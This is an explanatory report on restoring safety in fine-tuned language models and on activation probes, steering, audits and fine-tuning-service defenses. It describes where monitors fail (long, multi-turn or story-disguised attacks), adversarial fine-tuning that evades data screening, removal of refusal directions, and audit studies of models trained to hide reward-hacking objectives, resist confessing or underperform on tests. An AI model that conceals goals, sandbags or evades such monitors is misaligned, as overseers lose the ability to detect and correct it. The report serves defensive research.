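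Zhang and colleagues chose the example from 256 candidates. They looked for the one that brought the repaired model's answers closest to the aligned model's on harmful prompts and to the fine-tuned model's on task prompts. This selection requires the aligned checkpoint, but other people can reuse the chosen example without it. The choice of example affected safety in a separate test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where two general refusals reduced harmful answers from 95.2% to 0%, while a refusal about malware left them at 16.4%. Adding more examples hardly improved safety and began to reduce task performance.

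One example can be enough because different refusals push the weights in much the same direction. The researchers took the gradient from a single example, which is the change to the weights that training on it calls for, and split it into independent directions. In all four models they examined, the 20 strongest directions accounted for at least 86% of the gradient's squared size. These directions overlapped heavily with those from the full set of examples, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 out of 1. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) suggests why such training does little damage to the model's other abilities. When a model is trained to refuse using LoRA, the change to its weights is largely at right angles to what the existing weights do.

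One-shot repair is also the only method here that a customer can apply without holding the weights. Zhang and colleagues repaired a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 by uploading ten examples, the minimum allowed, to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Harmful answers fell from 12.4% to 0%. But a customer can do this only while the provider accepts new training jobs, and OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning.

### One patch for many customers

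A fine-tuning service may have thousands of customer models to repair and cannot choose a separate λ for each. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider train one patch for each aligned model it offers and add it to every version that customers fine-tune from that model. The patch is a LoRA adapter, even if the customer used full fine-tuning.

To train it, the provider simulates a customer who is damaging the model. It repeats two steps:

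- **Damage.** With the patch switched off, update the model on one batch of harmful examples and one batch of ordinary ones.
- **Repair.** Freeze the damaged model, switch the patch on, and update only the patch on refusals and ordinary examples.

The damage grows with every round of fine-tuning, so the patch has to work on both lightly and heavily damaged models. Li and colleagues made the patch using 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary examples of their own and no customer data. Adding it to a customer's model takes about half a second.

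They also tested the earlier methods side by side. The table gives the percentage of safe answers after full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B on three purely harmful datasets of different sizes.

| Repair | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 500 | Llama, 1,000 | Qwen, 100 | Qwen, 500 | Qwen, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| RESTA | 99 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
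| EnchTable | 100 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| Safe LoRA | 18 | 8 | 23 | 4 | 53 | 38 |
| One-shot | 100 | 67 | 13 | 36 | 53 | 2 |
| TRACE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When customers mixed harmful examples into ordinary task data, TRACE kept at least 94% of answers safe, and task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's. Safe LoRA kept 83% of answers safe on one of these mixtures, but the model's summarization score fell from 47% to 8%. When customers trained for 30 passes over the data, TRACE still kept at least 98.7% of answers safe.

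The one-shot results contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who report full recovery even after training on 1,000 harmful examples. The two teams used different harmful data, test questions and automated judges, and any of these could explain the difference. Methods also often do worse when tested by researchers who are proposing a competing method. One-shot repair takes so little compute that a deployer can reasonably try it first, but they should not assume it has worked until the repaired model passes a test.

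A single strength setting can serve a mixed group of customers badly. When Li and colleagues raised RESTA's strength setting, λ, until 74.4% of a malicious customer's answers were safe, a harmless customer's summarization score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. When they replaced the usual safety vector in RESTA's formula with TRACE's patch, they reached 97.8% safety and a summarization score of 46.3%. The quality of the vector therefore seems to matter more than the rule for adding it.

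TRACE's perfect scores call for some caution. The harmful examples behind the patch come from the BeaverTails dataset, and the 1,000-example test comes from SafeRLHF. Some of the same people built both, so the test may be easier for TRACE than it looks. The main experiments measure safety and task accuracy but not how often a patched model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Li and colleagues also assume that customers can reach the model only through an API and never receive the weights or the patch. They leave attacks designed around the patch to future work.

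### A survey of public fine-tunes and a reusable patch

In most of these tests, researchers used models they had damaged themselves. Han and Takahashi examined models that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026). They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, filtered for well-documented ones, and picked a varied set by hand. Their main study covers 14 checkpoints, nine from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the Qwen3-1.7B family. Each family includes the aligned model as a reference.

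The evaluation combined results from 15 benchmarks, with 12,538 prompts in total, into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is always better. The Safety score measures resistance to harmful requests, and the Cyber score measures resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks. The Excess score measures how willingly the model answers harmless questions, and the General score measures knowledge and reasoning.

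Their repair, the Safety Direction Adapter (SDA), starts from the aligned model. The repairer runs harmful and harmless prompts through it and records the activations at the end of each prompt. In each layer, the average for harmless prompts is subtracted from the average for harmful ones, and the result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v. The patch then changes certain weight matrices W in that layer by

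ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

This multiplies the part of the layer's output along v by 1 + λ. Han and Takahashi used a λ of 0.2 for the small models, which increases that part by 20%. Finding the directions takes one or two minutes on an older graphics processor. The result is a small adapter that anyone can attach to any fine-tune of the same aligned model and later remove.

The table shows the average effect of fine-tuning, compared with the aligned model, and the average effect of then adding SDA, both in points.

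| Score | Llama: fine-tuning | Llama: adding SDA | Qwen: fine-tuning | Qwen: adding SDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −4.9 | +8.5 | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| Cyber | −4.8 | +2.9 | −2.3 | +9.0 |
| Excess | +2.6 | −2.1 | −20.1 | −1.9 |
| General | −9.5 | 0.0 | −9.2 | +0.7 |
| Average of the four | −4.2 | +2.3 | −7.7 | +2.8 |

SDA recovered about 55% of the loss in the average score on the Llama models and about 36% on the Qwen models, but it did not restore most of what fine-tuning had taken away. On the Llama models, it more than made up for the lost safety but, on average, recovered none of the lost general ability. The Qwen models had mainly become too reluctant to answer harmless questions, and SDA made this slightly worse. Their average rose because they refused more harmful requests than before, including on Safety, where fine-tuning had not lowered their score.

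The Llama losses also depend heavily on one model. Han and Takahashi count the base checkpoint, which never had safety training, among the eight "fine-tunes", and it scores 17.5 points below the aligned model on Safety and 34.5 below on Cyber. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points on Safety and 0.6 on Cyber. Results vary widely between models, with one Llama fine-tune losing 14.2 points on Safety and another gaining 6.2. Uploaders' safety notes were a poor guide to these scores.

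The averages also hide some of SDA's failures. Three of the Llama fine-tunes had a lower average score after SDA than before it. The trade-off was worse on larger models. For fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, SDA recovered only about 10% of the average loss, and Excess fell by 4.4 points. For Qwen3.5-27B, Safety rose by 5.6 points, but Excess fell by 7.6 and General by 2.5, which left the average slightly lower than without SDA. A more aggressive version of SDA raised the small Qwen models' Cyber score by 26.8 points but lowered Excess by 21.8.

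The choice of harmless prompts explains part of this. The standard version of SDA uses harmless prompts from tests of excessive refusal and general knowledge, and subtracting them may push the patch away from good answers to such questions. When Han and Takahashi used ordinary Alpaca instructions instead, two of the problem models improved. The change in average score went from −1.8 to +0.5 for one Llama fine-tune and from +0.2 to +2.8 for a Qwen model trained on harmful data, although the Qwen model's gain in Safety shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

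Han and Takahashi also ran RESTA on the eight Llama fine-tunes. It raised the average score by 2.3 points, the same as SDA. Its gain in Safety was smaller (5.9 points), but it slightly improved Excess. A deployer whose users often ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as medicine, might reasonably prefer RESTA. SafetyLock, which steers the model's activations while the model runs, lowered the average by 2.4 points because the models refused far too often.

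The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Three AI judges voted on each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Relying on one judge could turn a gain in Safety into a loss. The prompts used for scoring and those used to build the patch didn't overlap, but they came from the same benchmarks, so SDA may do less well on unfamiliar kinds of requests. Han and Takahashi do not claim that SDA withstands attackers who adapt their prompts to the patched model or who can change its weights. They add that the same directions could help someone weaken refusals, and recommend controlling who receives the adapters. For a high-stakes release, they advise measuring the model with and without the patch before deciding whether to publish it.

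### When a checkpoint or the lineage is missing

A deployer can use any of these repairs even if the developer never published the base checkpoint. RESTA and Safe LoRA both work with an unaligned version made from the aligned one, and the other methods don't need a base checkpoint. To make the unaligned version, the deployer must be able to train the model, and should check that the licence allows making an unsafe version even for this purpose. A deployer who finds this too risky can use SDA, which needs only the aligned checkpoint.

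In 2024, Hsu and colleagues wrote that most open models came in both base and aligned versions. *SafeMERGE* used both versions of Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5, and Han and Takahashi tested both versions of Llama-3.2-1B. But a developer may publish both versions of one release and only the aligned version of the next, or publish both for only some sizes. A company choosing a newer model should therefore check that both versions are available at the exact size it plans to use, and save copies of both before fine-tuning.

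A missing aligned checkpoint is a bigger problem. An unknown lineage has the same effect, because the deployer cannot tell which aligned checkpoint to use. A safety vector from an unrelated model is useless even if the architecture matches, because the hidden units are in a different order and each number would be added to the wrong weight. For the same reason, EnchTable's surrogate should probably share the fine-tuned model's pretraining as well as its architecture. A lineage test that compares weights may identify the parent. Until then, the deployer can use one-shot repair or Antidote, and one-shot repair has better results.

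Someone who holds only an adapter can do little until they identify the model it was trained on. If that model is open, they can download the exact version and apply Safe LoRA. They can also run the model without the adapter, which restores the original refusals but loses the adapter's training for the task. If the model is closed, the holder cannot calculate V, which Safe LoRA needs, and the simplest solution is to send the adapter to the developer for projection. If a fine-tuning service keeps the adapter, the customer can ask the provider to repair it, or can submit another training job with safety examples.

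Deployers should test any repaired model on harmful requests, on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and on its actual task. The fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues (a different team from TRACE's) found that a defense's effect depends on the model's architecture and state of alignment, so good results on one model are weak evidence that the defense will work on another. None of these repairs can restrain a hostile holder of the weights, who can subtract the patch or fine-tune the model again.

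### What each method needs

Preparing a repair usually requires more than applying it. Once someone has made a RESTA vector, a TRACE patch or an SDA adapter, another party can apply it with only the fine-tuned weights. A developer could therefore publish a safety vector for its customers while keeping its base checkpoint private. The table lists what preparation and application require together. According to Li and colleagues, EnchTable's vector, like RESTA's, comes from a model deliberately made unsafe, so preparing it also requires harmful examples, though none from the customer.

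| Method | Fine-tuned model | Aligned checkpoint | Unaligned version | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Weights or adapter | Yes | Yes, made from the aligned checkpoint | About 100 harmful questions with answers |
| Safe LoRA | Adapter, or full weights | Yes | Yes, the base checkpoint or a version made from the aligned one | None if the base checkpoint is available |
| EnchTable | Weights or adapter | Yes, plus the model before fine-tuning if different | Yes, made for the purpose | Harmful examples |
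| Antidote | Weights and activations | No | No | About 1,000 harmful examples |
| One-shot repair | Weights, or access to a fine-tuning service | No, if reusing a published example | No | One refusal (ten for GPT-4.1) |
| TRACE | Weights | Yes | No, the training simulates it | Thousands of harmful and ordinary examples, plus refusals |
| SDA | Weights | Yes, with activations | No | About 6,000 harmful and harmless prompts |

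## Probes, steering and audits that need a model's internals

Probes and steering work on a model's activations as it runs, whereas weight repairs change the model before anyone uses it. Probes only read the activations, but steering changes them so that the model is more likely to refuse. Auditors also examine activations to look for behavior that a model doesn't show in ordinary conversation. Probes, steering and these audits all require access to the software that runs the model, which API customers usually don't have.

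### How a probe works

The simplest kind is a linear probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built one to detect harmful requests, in four steps:

1. Collect labelled examples. Tsatsos used XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share many alarming words. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person.
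2. Run each example through the model and record the activations at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of them per token, and Tsatsos averaged each over the last eight tokens of the prompt.
3. Fit a direction. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds a weight for each of the 4,096 activations, plus an offset, so that unsafe prompts score high and safe ones score low.
4. Choose a threshold above which a prompt counts as unsafe.

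For activations x, weights w and offset b, the probe estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the fitted weights were (0.8, −0.3) with an offset of −0.5. A prompt with activations (1.5, 0.4) would score 1.2 − 0.12 − 0.5 = 0.58, which gives a probability of 0.64. The prompt would count as unsafe at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

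Different parties can carry out different stages of this work.

| Stage | What it needs | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Label examples | Prompts or conversations, and someone who can judge them | Anyone who knows the subject |
| Record activations | The weights, or a host that will run the examples and save the activations | Developer, host or holder of open weights |
| Fit the direction | The saved activations and labels | Anyone who receives both |
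| Set the threshold | The probe's scores on realistic traffic | Whoever runs the model and sees its traffic |
| Use the probe | Control of the serving stack | Host |

The holder of the weights records activations by adding a hook, a few lines of code that copy out the activations as the model runs. The finished probe for Llama-3.1-8B is only 4,097 numbers, so a developer can easily send it to a host. The tutoring company could label pupils' requests itself, but the host would have to do most of the remaining work, which its contract may forbid.

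Before negotiating for that access, the company should check whether a filter that reads only the text would work as well as a probe. Tsatsos compared probes with text-only classifiers using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On XSTest, probes on four base models scored 0.88 to 0.93, and the best text-only classifier scored 0.73. On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier scored 0.64 and the Llama probe scored 0.67. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sounded dangerous. For some models and kinds of request, a deployer may therefore do nearly as well with a text filter, which it can run on its own.

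### Probes in production

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described probes they had run on real traffic or prepared for it. Each company trains and hosts its own models, so it already had everything listed in the table.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A simple linear probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts because the harmful request made up so little of the text. The team's preferred probe scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. It missed 3.0% of these attacks, despite being trained only on short prompts. Training an older type of probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

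When choosing a threshold, the team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. The preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26.3% of attacks that developed over several messages, and 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. A deployer that cares more about missed attacks could lower the threshold, but only if it controls that setting.

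Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt gave a slightly lower weighted error than the preferred probe (2.04% against 2.64%), but cost more than 10,000 times as much. (Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of the probe outperforms all the language models, but in their results table Flash has a lower error than that variant.) The best arrangement relied on the probe but sent Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least confident. Its error was lower than that of either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini, but that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

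Anthropic uses a similar two-stage design against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that scores the conversation continuously while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's.

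The company ran the system alongside the live service for a month from December 1, 2025, to see what it would flag, a test known as a shadow deployment. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version in which a separate model checked every exchange. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness. No tester found a method that got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

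Combining a probe with an outside classifier works well partly because they make different mistakes. On a set of known attacks, two outside classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than a probe's scores did with an outside classifier's. The probe needs access to the model's internals, but the classifier reads only text, so a deployer can run one on its own prompts and answers even if the host refuses to install a probe.

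### Whether a probe survives fine-tuning

A probe is trained on activations from one checkpoint, and fine-tuning may change those activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or unsafe requests among similar safe ones. Duan then quantized or fine-tuned the models and tested the unchanged probes in 2,520 cases that varied the model, probe, layer and type of change.

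| Change to the model | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% of cases | None |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the adapter into the model made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change to the weights and not from how the host serves the adapter.

The probes for personal information had large drops most often. Duan reports them in 57% of cases, but that figure includes quantization, which did little harm. Quantization caused only 16 large drops across all the probes, so at least 82% of the personal-information cases after fine-tuning must have had a large drop. The share after fine-tuning was at least 50% for harmful requests and at most 12% for distinguishing unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

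Tsatsos found that probes trained on four base models kept almost the same AUC on the developers' chat versions and on reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained from the same bases. On XSTest, AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A linear probe's score depends only on activations along the probe's direction, so activations can shift a long way at right angles to it without changing the score.

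The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most durable probe also used XSTest, and its AUC typically fell by only about 0.005. Where a probe reads activations may explain some of the remaining difference. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last words of a plain prompt, while Duan read them at the final token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the answer begins. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared these kinds of position in tests on text authorship. Probes that read the text itself transferred between base and final checkpoints with little loss, but probes that read the position where the answer forms transferred only partially. In one model, Gemma 3 4B, probes at that position transferred almost not at all on newspaper passages. Someone building a probe for many fine-tuned versions of a model should therefore probably try reading activations from the text of the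 request.

A probe's old threshold can stop working after fine-tuning even if its AUC is stable, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and fine-tuning can raise or lower them all together. When Tsatsos moved the probes to the DeepSeek models without changing their thresholds, the share of harmless but alarming prompts they flagged rose from 29–42% to 38–68%. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one set, XSTest, caught only 19–34% of those in another, OR-Bench. Whoever runs the probe should test it again after every fine-tuning job and reset the threshold on prompts like those the model's users send.

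Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. The repairer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, then fits a map that converts the new activations into the old ones. The unchanged probe then reads the converted activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the fairly lenient standard of recovering half the lost AUC or bringing it above 0.70. The probes for personal information and harmful requests recovered nearly all their loss. One map per layer worked for all four probes, so the method would suit a fine-tuning service with many customer models.

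A company needs both checkpoints to make the map, so it can't make one if it has deleted the original model or never knew which model that was. It can still train a new probe on the fine-tuned model if it has the labelled examples. Duan found that this typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. A company should therefore keep the examples as well as the finished probe. Neither Duan nor Tsatsos tested the case where a customer fine-tunes a model specifically to fool the probe.

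### Steering a fine-tuned model with SafetyLock

SafetyLock applies one set of steering directions to many fine-tuned models. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, extract the directions from the original aligned model. (This is not the Zhu whose team built the independence tests for lineage.) They work with attention heads, the components in each layer that bring in information from earlier parts of the text:

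1. Run pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same questions through the original model, and record the activations of every head.
2. Train a small probe on each head to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, and keep the most accurate heads. The team kept 24 for Llama-3-8B and 48 for Llama-3-70B.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average activations for unsafe answers from those for safe answers. The result is a direction θ.
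4. While a fine-tuned model writes, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head. Here σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary along θ, and α sets the strength.

Extraction takes two to ten minutes, and applying the directions to each fine-tuned model takes less than 0.01 seconds. The method can be this fast only if fine-tuning leaves the directions largely unchanged. In the head they examined most closely, Zhu and colleagues found almost identical patterns before and after fine-tuning. But Han and Takahashi, who tested SafetyLock on public fine-tunes, cite research in which refusal directions differed between base and post-trained models and transferred poorly.

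Steering a model during use requires control of the serving stack, and it lets the host change the strength at any time. For example, the tutoring company could ask for stronger steering for pupils than for teachers. Anyone who holds the fine-tuned weights can instead add the same adjustment permanently to the model's bias terms, which are constants the model adds at each layer. The adjustment is then part of the weights file, so a deployer can apply it before handing the model to a host that won't run special code. An API customer can't do either and has to ask the provider.

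In the original tests, SafetyLock cut the success rate of harmful requests on fine-tuned models from 54.2% to 0.03%. Against DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request inside nested fictional scenes, the rate fell from 98% to 2%. The share of ordinary requests the models answered fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. Han and Takahashi found the excessive refusals in models with about 1 billion parameters, whereas Zhu and colleagues had fine-tuned models of 8 to 123 billion. The number of heads and the strength of the intervention may therefore need separate tuning for small models.

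Like the weight repairs, SafetyLock cannot restrain a hostile party that holds the weights. Han and Takahashi cite an experiment in which removing a refusal direction from Qwen chat models let up to about 80% of harmful requests succeed.

### Finding a hidden behavior

An auditor often has a harder task than someone building a probe, because the auditor may not know what to look for. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could use the model only through an API, without access to its weights or training data.

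The game is good evidence that deeper access can help, but it doesn't show which kind of access helped, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have mattered.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much access to internals helps an audit, using many more models. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behavior through either 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using two methods of different strength. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

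With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best additions did not use activations or weights:

| Addition to ordinary chat | What the model does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Continues a piece of raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continues an answer whose opening words the auditor has written | 51.6% |

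In all three cases, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without the helper, these tools did no better than chat.

Tools that use a model's internals gave mixed results. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned from documents, but made little difference on those that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering models toward honesty was harmful overall, with a success rate of 22.3%, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

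In some audits, the internals contained useful evidence that the agent couldn't interpret. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A tool that breaks activations into recognizable concepts correctly found concepts related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. The agent, Haiku 4.5, was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as agents improve.

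The three best tools count as black-box, but many API customers couldn't use them because the tools require control over the exact text that reaches the model, including the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A chat service that adds these markers itself doesn't give customers that control. An auditor who can't get the weights should therefore ask for raw text input, which a host can grant much more easily.

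### What training data adds

The most successful AuditBench tools seem to work partly by making the model reveal its training data. Text completion did best on models that had learned their behavior from documents, finding it in more than 80% of audits. User sampling, which makes the model write users' messages, exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated such users. Ordinary chat rarely found this behavior, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped.

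An auditor with the actual training data would not have to reconstruct it. Half of the 6,000 conversations used to teach a behavior in AuditBench demonstrated that behavior, so someone reading a sample would probably notice it quickly. The agent did not have this data, so the experiment can't show how much it would have helped. It would probably help most on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, because no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on those models.

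Training data is less useful to an auditor if it is too large to read or doesn't show the problem clearly. A developer's pretraining data may contain trillions of words, and a model can learn to exploit a scoring system even if no example contains instructions to do so. A customer's fine-tuning dataset is usually much smaller, and the fine-tuning service already holds it, so reading it is a natural part of auditing a fine-tuning job.

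Weights can partly substitute for missing data. Sheshadri and colleagues describe earlier work in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. An auditor needs both checkpoints to make this comparison and can't do it if the developer hands over only the final version.

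### Which questions need internals

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how much of a model's internals an auditor could see, how many queries or examples the auditor had, and the size of the auditor's own probe. They did not test access to weights or training data. Their three audits asked very different questions:

- Fairness: how far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups?
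- Manipulation: did the company report the model's real response to a query, or its response to a different one?
- Lying: is a language model's answer a lie?

The fairness and manipulation audits used small classifiers, while the lying audit used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The fairness results are errors in the estimated gap, so lower is better. The other results are AUCs.

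| Audit | Effect of seeing internals | Effect of more queries or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with a reasonably large probe |
| Manipulation | AUC is 0.50 with predictions alone; raw scores add 0.08 and hidden layers a further 0.11 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, but not with predictions alone |
| Lying | One hidden layer adds 0.13 to AUC; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 to AUC without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

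Fairness is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them. In the manipulation audit, the company had picked a false response that looked plausible, and an auditor could tell that it belonged to another query only from the raw scores and activations. A regulator who suspects that a company is manipulating its answers has a strong reason to ask for internals, and ideally, someone independent should record them.

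When detecting lies, access to internals could partly make up for having fewer labelled examples, and vice versa. With one hidden layer and 100 labelled conversations, the probe reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 with no hidden layers and 3,000 conversations. With both hidden-layer access and 3,000 conversations, it reached 0.98. Full access raised the AUC by 0.21 for Mistral's model but by only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

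These high scores apply only to the type of lie in the training examples. On other types, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and on one type it was close to chance. Adding training examples often lowered the scores on these other types. An instruction in the training conversations told the model to deceive, so the probe may have learned to recognize the effects of that instruction rather than lies in general.

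This helps explain why access to internals helped Goyal and colleagues a lot but helped little in AuditBench. Goyal and colleagues gave their probes labelled examples of the exact problem they had to detect, whereas the AuditBench agent had no examples and had to guess the problem from a huge range of possibilities. Internals are most useful when an auditor already suspects a specific problem and can collect examples of it. An auditor without a specific suspicion will usually do better starting with varied prompts and any available training data.

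Auditors may still need more than prompts to find some hidden problems. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Such a model could lead an auditor who relies on its answers to underestimate its abilities.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes interfaces that let an auditor use some internal tools while the company keeps the weights. For lie detection, the host might need to provide activations from only one layer near the output, since further layers added little on most models. The auditor also needs enough time. Sheshadri and colleagues had to refine their internal tools on 12 practice models before an agent could use them, but Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators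 had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

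## Fine-tuning services

A company that fine-tunes closed models for its customers can choose from more defenses than any other party. It has the model before and after training, receives the customer's data, runs the training job, and hosts the finished model. The customer has only its own data and API access to the model. A customer who wants to remove a safeguard therefore has to evade whatever defenses the provider applies at each stage.

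Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that privacy rules, contracts or practical limits may stop a provider from inspecting all the customer data it holds. A cloud company that fine-tunes another developer's model also usually has no control over that model's original safety training. A developer that runs its own fine-tuning service, as OpenAI has done, can apply safety measures at every stage, from safety training to the model's answers.

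### Checking the customer and the data

A provider first decides whom to accept as a customer. Price doesn't deter attackers, because an attack can cost so little, but an identity check makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after the provider closes their account. In May 2026 Microsoft listed reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which trains the model by scoring its answers, as "gated" general availability. This presumably means that customers need approval. Such checks don't stop an honest customer's harmless data from weakening the model's refusals.

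The provider can screen the data before training starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. If any content exceeds a set severity, the job fails, and the customer pays nothing and gets a message naming the categories. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have their own settings for filtering the finished model's answers.

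Checks on training data can cause problems for customers who have good reasons to use unpleasant data. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed because the check had flagged 70 items for violence. The company was building a classifier and needed those examples. Microsoft had already approved its request to modify the content filters on deployed models, but the approval didn't apply to the training check. A provider that has vetted a customer could use what it learned to set that customer's screening threshold.

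In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a fine-tuning file for GPT-4.1 mini and several other models as unsafe, although the same file had worked with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's public moderation tool had reportedly flagged nothing in it, even at a very strict threshold. These reports come from customers, but they suggest that a provider needs an appeals process.

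Screening also misses attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran eight hostile datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. In a dataset where 1% of the examples were hostile, it flagged only harmless examples. Screening examples one at a time will catch careless customers and crude attacks, but a determined attacker can write data that passes.

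### Constraints during training

A provider that controls the training can limit what the model learns from harmful examples that the screen missed. The simplest way is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, propose a more elaborate method that starts before any customer data arrives. During the model's safety training, the developer adds a term to minimize:

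sharpness(θ) = H(θ) − min H(φ)

H(θ) is the model's loss on a set of harmful answers. This loss falls as those answers become more likely. The minimum is over all weights φ within a small distance of the current weights θ. The term is large if a small change to the weights would make harmful answers much more likely. Reducing the term makes the model respond less to harmful examples in later training.

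During the customer's job, the provider then decides how much each example counts. For a prompt x with the customer's answer y, it compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a standard refusal:

r = log [π(y | x) / π(refusal | x)]

It converts the scores in each batch into shares that add up to 1:

shareᵢ = exp(rᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ)

A safety-trained model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so a harmful example has a low r and little influence on the update. Suppose a batch contains a math problem with r = 2 and a harmful request with r = −1, and the setting τ is 1. The math problem gets 95% of the influence and the harmful request gets 5%. In ordinary training, each would get half.

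Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with four customer tasks, making a fifth of the training data harmful. On average, 7.0% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 33.6% after ordinary training, and the average task score rose from 62.6% to 63.5%. Harmful answers stayed below 2% on three tasks but reached 24.2% on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

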